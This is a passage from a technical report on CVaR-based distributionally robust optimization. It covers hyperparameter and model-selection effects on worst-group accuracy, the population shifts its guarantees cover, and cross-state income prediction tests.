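| Worst-group accuracy | 64.4% | 66.4% |
| Average accuracy | 82.5% | 82.8% |

The group definitions probably do not explain the disagreement. The 16 groups in *DORO* cover age, attractiveness and hair style as well as gender, but the smallest group is the same in both experiments.

This is partly due to the grid of α values that Liu and colleagues searched. They tried 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 on every dataset and added 0.00852 only for CelebA. They tested nothing between 0.00852 and 0.1, so the best value for their set-up could lie in that gap. Their results on the other datasets are little test of the theory, because the smallest α they tried there was already many times the smallest group's share. On MultiNLI and CivilComments, they selected 0.5, the value closest to ERM.

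Batch size also affects the effective tail size. With α = 0.00852 and batches of 128, nearly all the weight in each update falls on the single image with the highest loss. About a third of random batches contain no image from the true tail, so their updates use an image from outside it. The effective tail was therefore somewhat wider than its nominal size, though not ten times as wide.

The remaining candidate is regularisation. Liu and colleagues used a penalty 100 times as strong and a learning rate one-hundredth as high. A network trained slowly and with heavy regularisation may be able to learn from one image per batch without memorising it or changing abruptly. Neither paper varied these settings one at a time, so this is a guess. The two experiments ended with nearly the same average and worst-group accuracy despite a twelvefold difference in α, which suggests that a good α for one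 set-up may not suit another. A sensible search would include the smallest group's share as well as much larger values, and would be repeated after any change to the batch size or the penalty.

### Swings from one epoch to the next

Worst-group accuracy under CVaR-DRO also depends heavily on when training stops. *DORO* measured test accuracy after every epoch on CelebA and calculated the standard deviation across epochs, in percentage points:

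| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.7 | 8.6 |
| CVaR-DRO | 11.5 | 21.5 |
| CVaR-DORO | 4.0 | 16.8 |
| χ²-DRO | 8.9 | 19.1 |
| χ²-DORO | 1.6 | 13.0 |

The two CVaR methods used α = 0.1, the two χ² methods used α = 0.3, and trimming removed 1% of each batch. Some of the variation is ordinary improvement during training, but ERM improves too, and its average accuracy hardly moved. Trimming reduced the variation, but it was still larger than ERM's, so outliers are probably one of several causes. Another may be that the tail changes as the model learns, so successive updates push the model in different directions.

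With swings this large, worst-group accuracy depends partly on chance if a developer keeps the last epoch. The 66.4% for CVaR-DRO on CelebA comes from the best of 30 epochs, selected using validation images with group labels. Early stopping is part of the method and requires a stopping criterion.

### What tuning for average accuracy costs

Liu and colleagues measured how much choosing the wrong criterion lowers worst-group accuracy. They trained the same methods on Waterbirds and CelebA, selecting the settings and stopping time once by worst-group validation accuracy and once by average validation accuracy. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the test data.

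| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | Waterbirds, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | Not reported | 47.2% | Not reported |
| CVaR-DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

CVaR-DRO lost 14 points on Waterbirds and 28 on CelebA. JTT lost more, and its lead over CVaR-DRO on Waterbirds shrank from 11 points to half a point. Much of the apparent difference between these methods therefore depends on group labels in the validation data, even though they don't use group labels for training.

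Liu and colleagues tuned ERM for worst-group accuracy, which gave it information that CVaR-DRO did not have when it scored 36.1% on CelebA. ERM's higher score of 47.2% therefore does not show that CVaR-DRO does harm when nobody has group labels. For a developer with group-labelled validation data, the fair comparison is between the results tuned for the worst group, where CVaR-DRO has higher worst-group accuracy than ERM on both datasets.

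For a developer without labels, the nearest benchmark is the ERM model that Sagawa and colleagues trained to convergence with standard settings. Its worst-group accuracy was 60.0% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA, compared with 62.0% and 36.1% for CVaR-DRO tuned for average accuracy. The comparison is rough because the results come from separate experiments, but it doesn't suggest a consistent benefit from CVaR-DRO.

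### Selecting without group labels

*DORO* contains the like-for-like comparison missing from Liu and colleagues' results. The researchers trained models on CelebA with five methods and selected the best epoch of each run in four ways: using group labels, by highest average accuracy, by lowest CVaR at α = 0.2, and by lowest CVaR after trimming 0.5% of the validation data. The robust methods also used α = 0.2 in training, and the trimmed ones used ε = 0.005. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the test data.

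| Training method | Group labels | Highest average accuracy | Lowest CVaR | Lowest trimmed CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.9% | 45.8% | 44.8% | 44.5% |
| CVaR-DRO | 49.9% | 39.3% | 38.7% | 38.8% |
| CVaR-DORO | 72.2% | 45.4% | 39.8% | 41.3% |
| χ²-DRO | 63.4% | 20.7% | 21.4% | 25.5% |
| χ²-DORO | 65.4% | 22.1% | 29.8% | 23.6% |

CVaR-DORO beat ERM by 18 points when group labels were used to select the model. Without group labels, ERM had the highest mean under all three selection rules, although its lead over CVaR-DORO was negligible when the rule was average accuracy. This second comparison slightly favours CVaR-DORO, because the researchers had used group labels to choose its α and ε.

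Even after training on CVaR, the model with the lowest CVaR does not always have the lowest loss on the worst group. For CVaR-DRO and CVaR-DORO, selecting by CVaR was worse than selecting by average accuracy, sometimes slightly and sometimes clearly.

*DORO* also argues that no selection rule without group labels can be guaranteed to do better than selecting by average accuracy. Suppose that model A makes fewer errors than model B on the validation data, but a rule picks B. If the group that matters consists of the cases B gets wrong, B has zero accuracy on that group and A does at least as well. Someone who knows nothing about the groups cannot rule this out. A better rule has to assume something about the groups, such as that the members of each group share a visible feature.

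*Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) makes one such assumption by training a second network as the opponent, which limits the worst case to reweightings that this network can represent. Its selection rule, Minmax, scores each saved model against the opponents saved during training and keeps the model with the best worst score. On BiasedSST, a sentiment dataset with a planted shortcut, stopping by average accuracy gave a robust accuracy of 0, while Minmax recovered about 60% of the accuracy possible with group labels. A cheaper version, which keeps only 2 of the 50 saved models at any time, came within a point of full Minmax. Minmax also beat average accuracy for choosing the other settings, but by a smaller margin.

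A more recent approach uses groups inferred by the model in place of real ones. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) repeatedly assigns examples to groups and computes a pseudo worst-group accuracy from those assignments. It stops adding iterations when this accuracy drops below the best so far by more than sampling error would explain. If the best accuracy is 70% and the worst inferred group has 100 validation examples, the rule allows a drop of about 9 points. Between the second and third iterations, the pseudo worst-group accuracy fell from 70.2% to 65.7% on CelebA and from 82.1% to 79.3% on Waterbirds.

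The researchers compared how the inferred and true worst-group accuracies ranked the training epochs. The rankings agreed less well on one dataset of handwritten digits, but the selected model still reached 93.7% accuracy on the true worst group. This is encouraging, but the rule uses the same model to find the groups and to estimate its accuracy on them, so it could miss a group that the model never separated from the rest.

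*Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) used a rule without group labels to choose the strength of an additional training term. Compared with a matched continuation of training, average accuracy rose by 2.1 points, but worst-group accuracy fell by 12.6 points (confidence interval 3.7 to 21.6). The paper concludes that anyone who wants high worst-group accuracy needs group labels or a proxy they can justify. It recommends setting the term's strength to zero when there is no labelled set for checking and no specific requirement that the term serves.

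### When average accuracy is a good guide

The largest test of tuning on tabular data led to a different conclusion about average accuracy. In *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022) trained more than 340,000 model configurations across eight datasets and 17 types of model. The types included CVaR-DRO, χ²-DRO, their trimmed versions, Group DRO, three methods from the fairness literature, ordinary neural networks and several tree ensembles. Tree ensembles, such as XGBoost and LightGBM, combine the predictions of many small decision trees and are trained to minimize average loss, without trying to protect any group.

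The table shows the highest worst-group accuracy that each method reached with any configuration on three of the datasets, so the results assume ideal model selection.

| Method | ACS Income | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, ERM | 79.1% | 81.4% | 71.5% |
| Neural network, CVaR-DRO | 58.2% | 71.2% | 60.6% |
| Neural network, χ²-DRO | 64.1% | 70.7% | 67.6% |
| Neural network, CVaR-DORO | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.0% |
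| Neural network, Group DRO | 78.3% | 80.7% | 68.2% |
| XGBoost | 79.6% | 83.6% | 71.1% |
| LightGBM | 79.8% | 83.7% | 71.8% |

CVaR-DRO did worse than ERM on five of the eight datasets, by 7 to 23 points, and slightly better on the other three, even though Gardner and colleagues tuned it more extensively. They combined every network setting in the ERM grid with several values of α, from 0.001 to 0.6, which gave 2,835 configurations, compared with 405 for ERM.

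However, these losses are suspiciously large. The COMPAS grid for CVaR-DORO included a trimming level of 0.001. In batches of 128, that rounds down to trimming zero examples, so CVaR-DORO at that level is the same as CVaR-DRO. Yet the best CVaR-DORO configuration beat the best CVaR-DRO one by 10 points on COMPAS, while trimming added less than 1 point there in the original *DORO* experiments. Gardner and colleagues used different code for the two methods, which may account for part of the gap. ERM's narrower lead over CVaR-DORO and Group DRO in the table does not depend on the CVaR-DRO results. One robust method outside the table, which penalizes the variance of the losses, beat ERM on all three datasets by 0.3 to 1.4 points.

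Tree ensembles matched or outperformed the robust networks almost everywhere. On ACS Income and two other large datasets, XGBoost had significantly higher overall and worst-group accuracy than Group DRO and χ²-DRO. Gardner and colleagues do not know whether this advantage comes from how trees divide the data or from averaging many trees. Standard training procedures for trees cannot use the DRO losses, so comparing the robust networks with trees changes both the model type and the objective. Comparing them with ERM networks isolates the effect of the objective.

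Trees were also easier to tune. When the researchers ranked each method's configurations from best to worst, accuracy declined more slowly for trees. On ACS Income, they report that 12,000 XGBoost runs took one CPU-day, or about 7 seconds each. The 3,250 runs of χ²-DRO took 58 GPU-days, or about 26 minutes each. With default settings, XGBoost had a worst-group accuracy of 79.7% on ACS Income, as good as with tuning. Small datasets still needed tuning. On 1,000 German credit records, the default settings gave 55% and the best gave 82%.

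In this study, average accuracy was a good basis for selecting a model, with a median correlation of 0.87 with worst-group accuracy across datasets and methods. Selecting by CVaR was much riskier because it significantly reduced worst-group accuracy for χ²-DRO and Group DRO on some datasets. The tree ensembles with the lowest CVaR, however, came close to the best worst-group accuracy that tree ensembles reached. Part of the difference may be that a neural network can lower its CVaR by keeping its predicted probabilities near one half.

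These findings do not contradict the losses on CelebA, because the groups are defined differently. Gardner and colleagues grouped people by two attributes, usually race and sex, but not by label. Each group therefore contained both easy and hard cases, and a better model tended to improve accuracy in every group. In CelebA, the worst group is the people for whom the shortcut gives the wrong answer, so relying on the shortcut raises average accuracy but harms that group.

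Tuning for average accuracy may also explain some weak results for robust methods on images. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports on over 100,000 models trained with 26 methods on 168 pairs of source and target data. The researchers did not test CVaR-DRO but included Group DRO and BPA, a related method that infers its groups. On datasets where they created the shifts themselves, they set aside 15% or 20% of the training data for validation, tried three learning rates and used validation accuracy to decide when to stop training. They kept Group DRO's own step size fixed.

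Under these conditions, Group DRO scored almost the same as the plain network on the balanced test sets, with 63.3% against 62.4% without pretraining and 81.2% against 81.5% with it. BPA scored 60.0% and 75.7%. Jeon and colleagues also plot how sensitive 14 of the methods, including Group DRO and BPA, are to their settings, but they average the results over all the datasets, which can hide a setting that helps on one and hurts on another. The study shows how the methods perform when a developer tunes them on ordinary source data, but not how much better they could do with a validation set that revealed the worst group.

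### How many group labels are enough

Labelling a validation set is much cheaper than labelling the training data, and a small set may be sufficient. Liu and colleagues tuned JTT on progressively smaller parts of the validation data and measured worst-group accuracy on the full test set:

| Share of the validation set | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| All | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| One fifth | 84.0% | 81.1% |
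| One tenth | 86.9% | 81.1% |
| One twentieth | 76.0% | 82.2% |

One tenth of the Waterbirds validation set is 119 images, and one twentieth of the CelebA validation set is 993. If the CelebA subset kept the training proportions, it contained only eight or nine blond men, and an accuracy of 80% measured on so few has a standard error of about 14 points. JTT's good result on this subset is probably partly due to a short list of candidate models, most of which may have been reasonable. CVaR-DRO could need more labels than JTT because its accuracy varies so much between epochs, which leaves more bad models that could be selected by a noisy criterion.

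*ShakyPrepend* (2026), which introduces a method for learning with many known groups, compares tuning for total loss with tuning for worst-group loss on a problem built so that different models minimize each. Tuning for the worst group reduced worst-group loss with 26,000 training points, but with 260 it could produce a higher worst-group loss than tuning for total loss did. The paper recommends tuning for total loss when data are scarce.

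Having many groups causes a similar problem, because the lowest of many noisy accuracies may be low by chance. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), a collection of image datasets with adjustable groups, suggests averaging the accuracy of the three worst groups. With enough groups, models selected this way had higher worst-group accuracy on the test data than models selected by the single worst group. In one setting with many groups, even average accuracy was a slightly better criterion than worst-group accuracy.

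A developer can also use each criterion for a different choice. In a test on a WILDS dataset, *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) chose the stopping epoch by the lowest average validation loss and used group labels only to choose among 21 levels of robustness. This requires fewer comparisons on the small groups, but it may miss an epoch that serves them well. Group labels also cannot make up for a poor set of candidates. One method in the test trained without groups, combining the average loss with a smoothed maximum over individual examples. Even when its robustness level was chosen by worst-group accuracy, the selected model was 89.9% accurate on average and 18.5% accurate on the worst group.

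## Which new populations the guarantee covers

A CVaR model's guarantee holds only for populations inside its uncertainty set. A target population is in that set if no combination of input and label is more than 1/α times as common there as in the source population. One such combination is "a person of this age, job and schooling who earns more than $50,000". At α = 0.1, it can be at most ten times as common in the target as in the source.

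*Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) gives an equivalent condition. The source must be a mixture of the target and another distribution, with the target making up at least a fraction α. Suppose α is 10%, and a developer tries to select 10% of the source so that the selection matches the target. If some kind of case is 20 times as common in the target as in the source, the selection would need twice as many of those cases as the source contains. If no kind of case is more than 10 times as common, the source contains enough of every kind. The target then counts as a group with a share of at least α, so the theorem about groups applies, and the model's average loss on the target is at most its CVaR on the source.

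Only increases in a group's share matter, because a group that shrinks or disappears never reaches the cap. The table shows how small α must be for the guarantee to hold when only group proportions change.

| Change from source to target | Largest increase | Largest α that covers the target |
|---|---|---|
| A 10% minority disappears | 1.1 times (the majority) | 0.9 |
| A minority grows from 5% to 25% | 5 times | 0.2 |
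| A minority grows from 5% to 50% | 10 times | 0.1 |
| Blond men in CelebA grow from 0.85% to 25% | 29 times | 0.034 |

Many realistic shifts break the condition slightly, because it applies to every kind of case, however rare. If an input follows a bell curve and its mean moves at all, the most extreme values in one direction become more common by an unlimited factor, and no α covers the target completely. But if losses lie between 0 and B, a weaker bound still holds:

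average loss on the target ≤ CVaR + (uncovered share × B)

The uncovered share is the fraction of the target population in excess of a cap, which limits each kind of case to 1/α times its source frequency. The part within the cap contributes at most the CVaR to the average loss, and each uncovered case has a loss of at most B. For the bell curve with α = 0.1, the uncovered share is about 1% if the mean moves by one standard deviation and 28% if it moves by two.

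### What breaks coverage

CVaR can only reweight cases from the source, not add cases the source lacks. If a hospital's slides have a colour that no training slide had, the colour's frequency rises by an infinite factor, and no α is small enough for the guarantee to cover that hospital.

*Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of this kind at a large American online retailer. The company wanted to predict which new customers would not buy again within a year. Its training data came from customers who first bought between January and September 2012, when no promotion took more than 20% off. In October 2012 it launched a "buy one, get two free" offer, and it used the model on customers who joined from October 2013. On a two-dimensional map of the customers' features, the two populations fell in mostly separate regions.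 This gives good reason to doubt that the training data covered the later customers, although such maps can exaggerate separation and do not measure how much more common each kind of customer became.

The guarantee can also exclude a target population because a group is present in the source but too rare there. At α = 0.1, the guarantee covers a group's growth only up to tenfold, so a group that makes up 0.5% of the source can make up at most 5% of the target. Modest changes in several features can together exceed the limit. If five independent features each take some value twice as often in the target, the combination of all five values is 32 times as common, and α has to be 0.031 or less for the guarantee to hold. A developer who compares the two populations one feature at a time would see only a doubling in each and could miss the problem.

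Changes in the relation between input and label count towards the same limit:

increase in a case = increase in its input × increase in its label given that input

Suppose 30% of people with a certain profile earn more than $50,000 in one state and 60% do in another. If the profile is equally common in both states, high earners with that profile are twice as common in the second, which α = 0.2 covers. If the profile is instead three times as common in the second state, they are six times as common there. This exceeds the limit of five, although α = 0.2 would cover either change alone.

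CVaR can cover moderate conditional shifts because it reweights inputs and labels together. If the input distribution stays the same, a label with probability at least α for a given input in the source can become certain for that input in the target. The guarantee does not cover targets where a label appears with an input it never occurred with in the source.

The retailer's data also contained a conditional shift. Before the campaign, customers who received larger discounts by email were more likely to leave, and afterwards they were less likely to. Whether a reversal like this breaks coverage depends on the rates. If departures at some discount level fell from 70% to 30%, customers who stayed would be 2.3 times as common at that level, which is within the limit for α = 0.1. If departures fell from 99% to 1%, they would be 99 times as common, which exceeds it. The company could not have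 checked this when it deployed the model, because it takes a year to learn whether a customer has left. Unlabelled data from a target population can show which inputs have become more common but not how the labels have changed.

### Why ERM can still win on a covered population

The guarantee sets an upper bound on the loss for every covered target. Duchi and Namkoong point out that it does not ensure that the robust model beats ERM on any particular target.

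Suppose group B makes up 10% of the source, group A makes up the rest, and α = 0.1. The ERM model has a loss of 0.2 on every member of A and 1.0 on every member of B. The robust model has a loss of 0.5 on every member of A and 0.7 on every member of B. Its CVaR is 0.7, against 1.0 for ERM, so CVaR training selects it. Every mixture of the two groups is in the uncertainty set, since even a target made up entirely of B has ten times the source's share of B, which is the maximum allowed when α = 0.1.

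| Share of B in the target | ERM loss | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (as in the source) | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| 30% | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 70% | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The robust model's loss never exceeds 0.7, as promised, but it is lower than ERM's only if B makes up more than half of the target population. Even if B's share triples from 10% to 30%, ERM has a loss of 0.44, compared with 0.56 for the robust model.

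The break-even point depends on how much the robust model gives up on A and gains on B:

break-even share of B = loss added on A / (loss added on A + loss removed on B)

Here both amounts are 0.3, so the break-even share is 50%. The break-even share is much lower for the lopsided and even models at the start of the report. The even model was 4 points less accurate on the majority and 50 points more accurate on the minority, so it has the higher overall accuracy once the minority exceeds 4/54, or 7.4%, of the target, compared with 5% in the source. A robust model that loses little majority accuracy relative to its minority gain can therefore do better after a slight shift, while one that loses more may need a larger shift than ever occurs.

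Training with CVaR does not always increase the average error. Duchi and Namkoong show that if a linear model is correct for everyone and the noise around it is symmetric with a single peak, the same parameters minimise both the mean and the CVaR of the squared error.

In their simulation, they trained linear classifiers on 100 examples with five features, where a hidden direction determined the correct label and 10% of labels were wrong. They then rotated the hidden direction by up to 180 degrees, at which point every correct label is reversed. Without rotation, ERM had the lowest average loss. The order of the methods reversed as the rotation grew, and under large rotations the most robust of three DRO versions had the lowest average loss.

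One of those versions was χ²-DRO with a radius of 0.5. Calculating the divergence shows that its uncertainty set includes rotations only up to about 25 degrees, so much of the test lay outside any guarantee for that version. The result is also less impressive than it sounds, because a model that has learned little does well when the labelling rule reverses completely. With the loss used here, a classifier that outputs zero for everyone has a loss of 1 under any rotation, while a confident classifier that was correct before the reversal has a much higher loss after it.

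An alternative is to judge a model by its regret, which is its loss on a target minus the lowest loss any available model achieves there. If the two models in the example are the only ones available, the robust model's regret is highest when the target contains only A, and ERM's is highest when it contains only B. Both maximums are 0.3, so the robust model has no advantage in worst-case regret. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) proves that minimising worst-case loss can leave worst-case regret much higher than necessary, for instance when some populations have noisier labels than others.

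### When only the inputs change

In pure covariate shift, the relation between input and label stays fixed, so CVaR guards against more shifts than it needs to. Its worst case can consist of people whose labels happened to contradict a sensible prediction. A shift in the inputs alone could not produce such a population, because it would also include people with the same inputs but different labels.

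Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, therefore take the tail of the expected loss given the input. Let r(x) be the model's average loss over everyone with input x. The objective has the same threshold form as CVaR, with r(x) in place of each individual loss:

worst-case loss = the minimum over t of [ t + (1/α) × the average of max(0, r(x) − t) ]

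This equals the highest average loss over all targets in which no input is more than 1/α times as common as in the source. It is never higher than ordinary CVaR, and the two are equal when the input fully determines the label.

The difference can change which model training prefers. Suppose that 80% of people belong to group A and look identical to the model, and that 90% of them have a positive label. The other 20%, group B, each have a loss of 0.6. With cross-entropy and α = 0.2, consider two predictions for A:

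| Predicted chance of a positive label for A | Average loss on A | Ordinary CVaR | CVaR of the expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (the true rate) | 0.33 | 1.28 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Ordinary CVaR favours the second prediction, which discards the model's information about A and does not help B. The 8% of people who are in A and have a negative label have a loss of 2.30 under the accurate prediction, and they make up two-fifths of the tail. The new objective averages their losses with those of everyone else in A before taking the tail, so it favours the accurate prediction. Its tail consists entirely of B.

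The objective removes the effect of unlucky labels, but not all the effects of noise. If an input's two possible labels are equally likely, any model has an expected log loss of at least 0.69 on it, so that input can still fill the tail.

Estimating r(x) is the hard part, because most datasets contain only one label for each input. If several annotators label every example, a developer can average the losses for each one. With n inputs and m labels each, the error in estimating a fixed model's worst-case loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/√m or 1/√n, whichever is larger. But a defendant's record has only one outcome, so the method has to use information from similar people.

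Duchi and colleagues assume that losses are bounded and that both the loss and r(x) change gradually with the input. They require the opponent to give similar weights to similar inputs, so it cannot single out one unlucky person without also adding weight to similar people. The developer sets how quickly the weights may change. The method reduces to ERM if the weights cannot change at all, and becomes ordinary DRO over individual examples if they can change without limit. The version that worked best in the experiments also replaces the average excess over t with its root mean square, which makes estimation easier and gives an upper bound on the original objective.

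This version needs a lot of computation and data. It adds a variable for every pair of training examples, or 25 million variables for 5,000 examples. Its guaranteed error shrinks as n^(−1/(d+1)), where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of features. With nine features, halving that error takes 1,024 times as much data, compared with four times for a method whose error shrinks as 1/√n. In simulations with more than about 1,000 training examples, however, the method had a lower worst-case loss than ERM and ordinary DRO, even with 50 features.

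On COMPAS, Duchi and colleagues compared linear classifiers over 100 random splits of the data. For each of seven attributes, such as being young or being Black, they measured error rates for people with and without the attribute and took the higher of the two. Compared with ERM, ordinary CVaR-DRO with α = 0.4 raised this worst-group error for all seven attributes, by 1.2 to 7.4 percentage points. The new method, with the better of two smoothness settings, lowered it for six attributes, by 1.1 to 2.6 points, and raised it by 0.4 points for the seventh. These gains are small, but the comparison with ordinary CVaR supports the argument about noise, since reoffending is hard to predict from the recorded features.

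However, the guarantee no longer covers conditional shifts, in which the same inputs lead to different outcomes in a new population. For example, reoffending may depend on income or neighbourhood, which the data do not record and which can differ between populations. Duchi and colleagues propose a compromise in which the developer sets a limit on how much such hidden factors could change the expected loss at any given input. With a limit of zero, the method protects only against covariate shift, and as the limit rises, the method approaches ordinary DRO.

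### Measuring a finished model's worst case

A developer can also use the same idea to test a finished model. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024), the developer picks the attributes that matter, such as age, race or region, and estimates the model's highest average loss over all subpopulations that those attributes can define and that make up at least a fraction α of the data. This is the CVaR of the expected loss given the attributes. Choosing every input and the label as attributes gives ordinary CVaR, while choosing a single attribute gives a much less conservative test.

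A developer with a maximum acceptable loss can instead use the test to find the smallest α at which the worst-case loss is still acceptable. In the two-group example with a limit of 0.8, the ERM model meets the limit when α is at least 0.133. Its loss is therefore acceptable on any mixture in which B makes up at most 75% of the target, which is 7.5 times its share of the source. The robust model meets the limit at every α. To apply such a result to a new population, the developer has to assume that the expected loss for people with given attributes is the same as in the source.

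The procedure uses labelled data that played no part in training:

1. Split the data into several parts and set one aside.
2. On the other parts, train a second model to predict the first model's loss from the chosen attributes.
3. On the part set aside, average the highest predicted losses, using the fraction α.
4. Correct this figure by the average difference between actual and predicted losses in the predicted tail.
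5. Repeat with each part in turn and average the results.

The correction in step 4 is needed because the predicted losses are never exact. With it, the error of the final estimate shrinks as 1/√n under suitable conditions, even if the loss predictor improves more slowly. The test also takes far less computation than robust training, because it needs only one extra prediction problem, which any standard method can handle. It works on networks that fit their training data perfectly, because it measures losses on fresh data.

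Li, Namkoong and Xia applied it to models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, from the records of 4,788 patients. A linear model did about as well as three alternatives at every subpopulation size, which is reassuring for anyone who prefers a simpler model. But all four did badly on the worst 5% of patients, where the loss was as much as six times the average.

They also compared four networks that identify land use in satellite images from the WILDS collection. All four had an accuracy of about 60% on images from the training period. One of the conventional networks had the best average loss, while a network built on CLIP, a model pretrained on 400 million captioned images, did best on the worst-case test. On images taken several years later, the CLIP network was the most accurate, with 56% overall and 38% in Africa, compared with 51–53% and 31–33% for the others. The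 worst-case test therefore identified the most accurate model without any data from the later period. With only four models, one of which had far more varied pretraining than the rest, this is suggestive but not strong evidence that the test can predict performance after a shift in time.

### How large the uncertainty set should be

A larger uncertainty set covers more target populations but usually raises the loss on the likely ones. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) makes this trade-off explicit for Wasserstein DRO, a different method from CVaR-DRO. The Wasserstein distance between two populations is the smallest average distance that data points must move to turn one population into the other. The uncertainty set contains every distribution within Wasserstein distance r of the training data. Because points can move, the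 set can include distributions with inputs that the source lacks, which CVaR's set never does.

Their bound concerns the model's excess loss on the target, which is its loss there minus the lowest achievable loss there:

excess loss ≤ L × uncovered shift + price of robustness + a gap between the two populations + sampling error

L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as a data point moves. The uncovered shift is the distance from the target to the edge of the set, or zero if the target is inside. The price of robustness is how much the loss of the best source model could rise within the set. The gap, which is the same for every method, is the lowest achievable loss on the source minus the lowest on the target. ERM's bound has the same form, but it omits the price of robustness and multiplies L by the full distance between source and target.

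Suppose that L is 1, the target is 2 units from the source, and the price of robustness is 0.5 per unit of radius. These are the first two terms of the bound:

| Radius | L × uncovered shift | Price of robustness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Until the set reaches the target, each extra unit of radius lowers the first term by L and raises the second by at most L. Beyond that point, a larger radius can only raise the second term. The sum is therefore lowest when the radius equals the size of the shift, and a developer who doubles that radius to be safe can lose the whole benefit.

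A method can have a smaller bound without producing a better model. Li, Mao and colleagues give an example in which DRO with any radius below 1 produces the same decision as ERM, so the two have the same loss on every target, but their bounds differ once the radius exceeds the shift.

They also simulated a shop that must stock two products before it knows the demand, and for which running out of the second product costs more. They limited the set to changes in average demand, because an unrestricted Wasserstein set leads back to the ERM decision in this problem. When the radius equaled the true size of the shift, DRO generally had lower losses than ERM across 500 random directions, but not in all of them. It stocked more of the second product, which was a mistake when demand rose mainly for the first. In those cases, raising the radius far above the true shift made DRO increasingly worse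 than ERM.

The theorem does not apply to CVaR, but the bound with the uncovered share gives a similar trade-off. If training finds the exact minimum, the robust model's CVaR is no higher than that of the best source model. The robust model's loss on the target is therefore at most the best source model's average loss, plus the gap between that model's CVaR and its average loss, plus B times the uncovered share. Reducing α shrinks the uncovered share until the target is inside the set, and reducing it further only widens the gap.

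One reasonable choice for 1/α is the largest factor by which the developer thinks any important kind of case could plausibly become more common. When nobody can estimate this factor, Duchi and Namkoong suggest creating artificial shifts from the source data. For example, a developer can sort the training examples into five groups by label value, hold out a fifth of each group, and choose the amount of robustness that gives the lowest loss on the worst held-out group. This worked well in their simulations, but it assumes that future shifts will resemble differences already present in the source data.

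In the two-group example, a developer who expects B to grow from 10% to at most 30% of the target would set α to 1/3. The CVaR is then 0.44 for the ERM model and 0.56 for the robust one, so CVaR training would select the ERM model, which is the right choice for that target. It selects the robust model only when α falls below 0.2, where the set begins to include populations in which B is the majority.

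## Tests on new populations

CVaR-DRO often does no better than ERM on a new population, even if it helped the worst group in the population it was trained on. ACS Income is the clearest example. When models were trained and tested in the same state, CVaR-DRO's worst-group accuracy averaged 66.4% across three American states, against 63.7% for an ERM network. When they were trained in one of these states and tested in another, it averaged 60.9%, against 62.6% for ERM.

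### Income models moved between states

Kim and colleagues give these figures in the appendix to their TabPFN paper. In three of the six tests, the training and test data come from the same state. In the other three, a model trained on one state's data predicts incomes in another. The groups combine the income label with either sex or race, and each score averages the lowest accuracy among the sex groups and the lowest among the race groups. The table shows the mean worst-group accuracy and the standard deviation over three training runs.

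| Trained in | Tested in | ERM | CVaR-DRO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Arizona | 59.4% ± 1.6 | 64.4% ± 3.7 | +5.0 |
| Arizona | Massachusetts | 60.2% ± 2.9 | 59.4% ± 2.5 | −0.8 |
| Massachusetts | Massachusetts | 73.8% ± 0.6 | 72.9% ± 1.9 | −1.0 |
| Massachusetts | Michigan | 71.3% ± 0.7 | 68.6% ± 0.7 | −2.8 |
| Michigan | Michigan | 58.0% ± 1.9 | 61.9% ± 5.0 | +3.9 |
| Michigan | Arizona | 56.3% ± 2.4 | 54.7% ± 2.6 | −1.6 |

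The training state affects the scores more than the test state does. Models trained in Massachusetts scored between 69% and 74% in both test states, and the others scored between 55% and 64%. This is probably because high incomes are more common in Massachusetts, so a model trained there predicts them more often and correctly classifies more of the high earners in groups where most people earn less.

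The most informative comparison is therefore between each model's results in its home state and in the new one. CVaR-DRO lost 5.0 points when moved from Arizona, 4.3 from Massachusetts and 7.2 from Michigan. ERM gained 0.8 points when moved from Arizona, but lost 2.5 when moved from Massachusetts and 1.7 from Michigan.

Changes in group sizes cannot explain these losses, because worst-group accuracy does not depend on how many people each group contains. The groups are already split by income, so a change in the overall share of high earners would not matter either. Apart from chance, the losses must come from changes within the groups. For example, high-earning women in Michigan may have different occupations or working hours from high-earning women in Arizona.

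Chance could account for some of the differences. CVaR-DRO's deficit is about five times its standard error on the move from Massachusetts to Michigan, but smaller than its standard error on the other two moves. The gains within states are also uncertain, with standard errors of about 2.3 on the 5.0 points in Arizona and about 3.1 on the 3.9 points in Michigan. The averages give somewhat stronger evidence. CVaR-DRO's average was 5.5 points lower across states than within them, while ERM's was 1.1 points lower, and the difference between these drops is about 2.6 times its standard error. The standard errors are themselves rough because each method had only three runs.

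Mean group accuracy, which weights the four groups equally, varies much less between runs, so the comparison is clearer. CVaR-DRO was 2.7 to 4.3 points below ERM on every move, and each gap is several times its standard error. It averaged 73.6%, against 77.2% for ERM. ERM's average was only 0.7 points lower across states than within them, so robust training reduced accuracy more than the move did.

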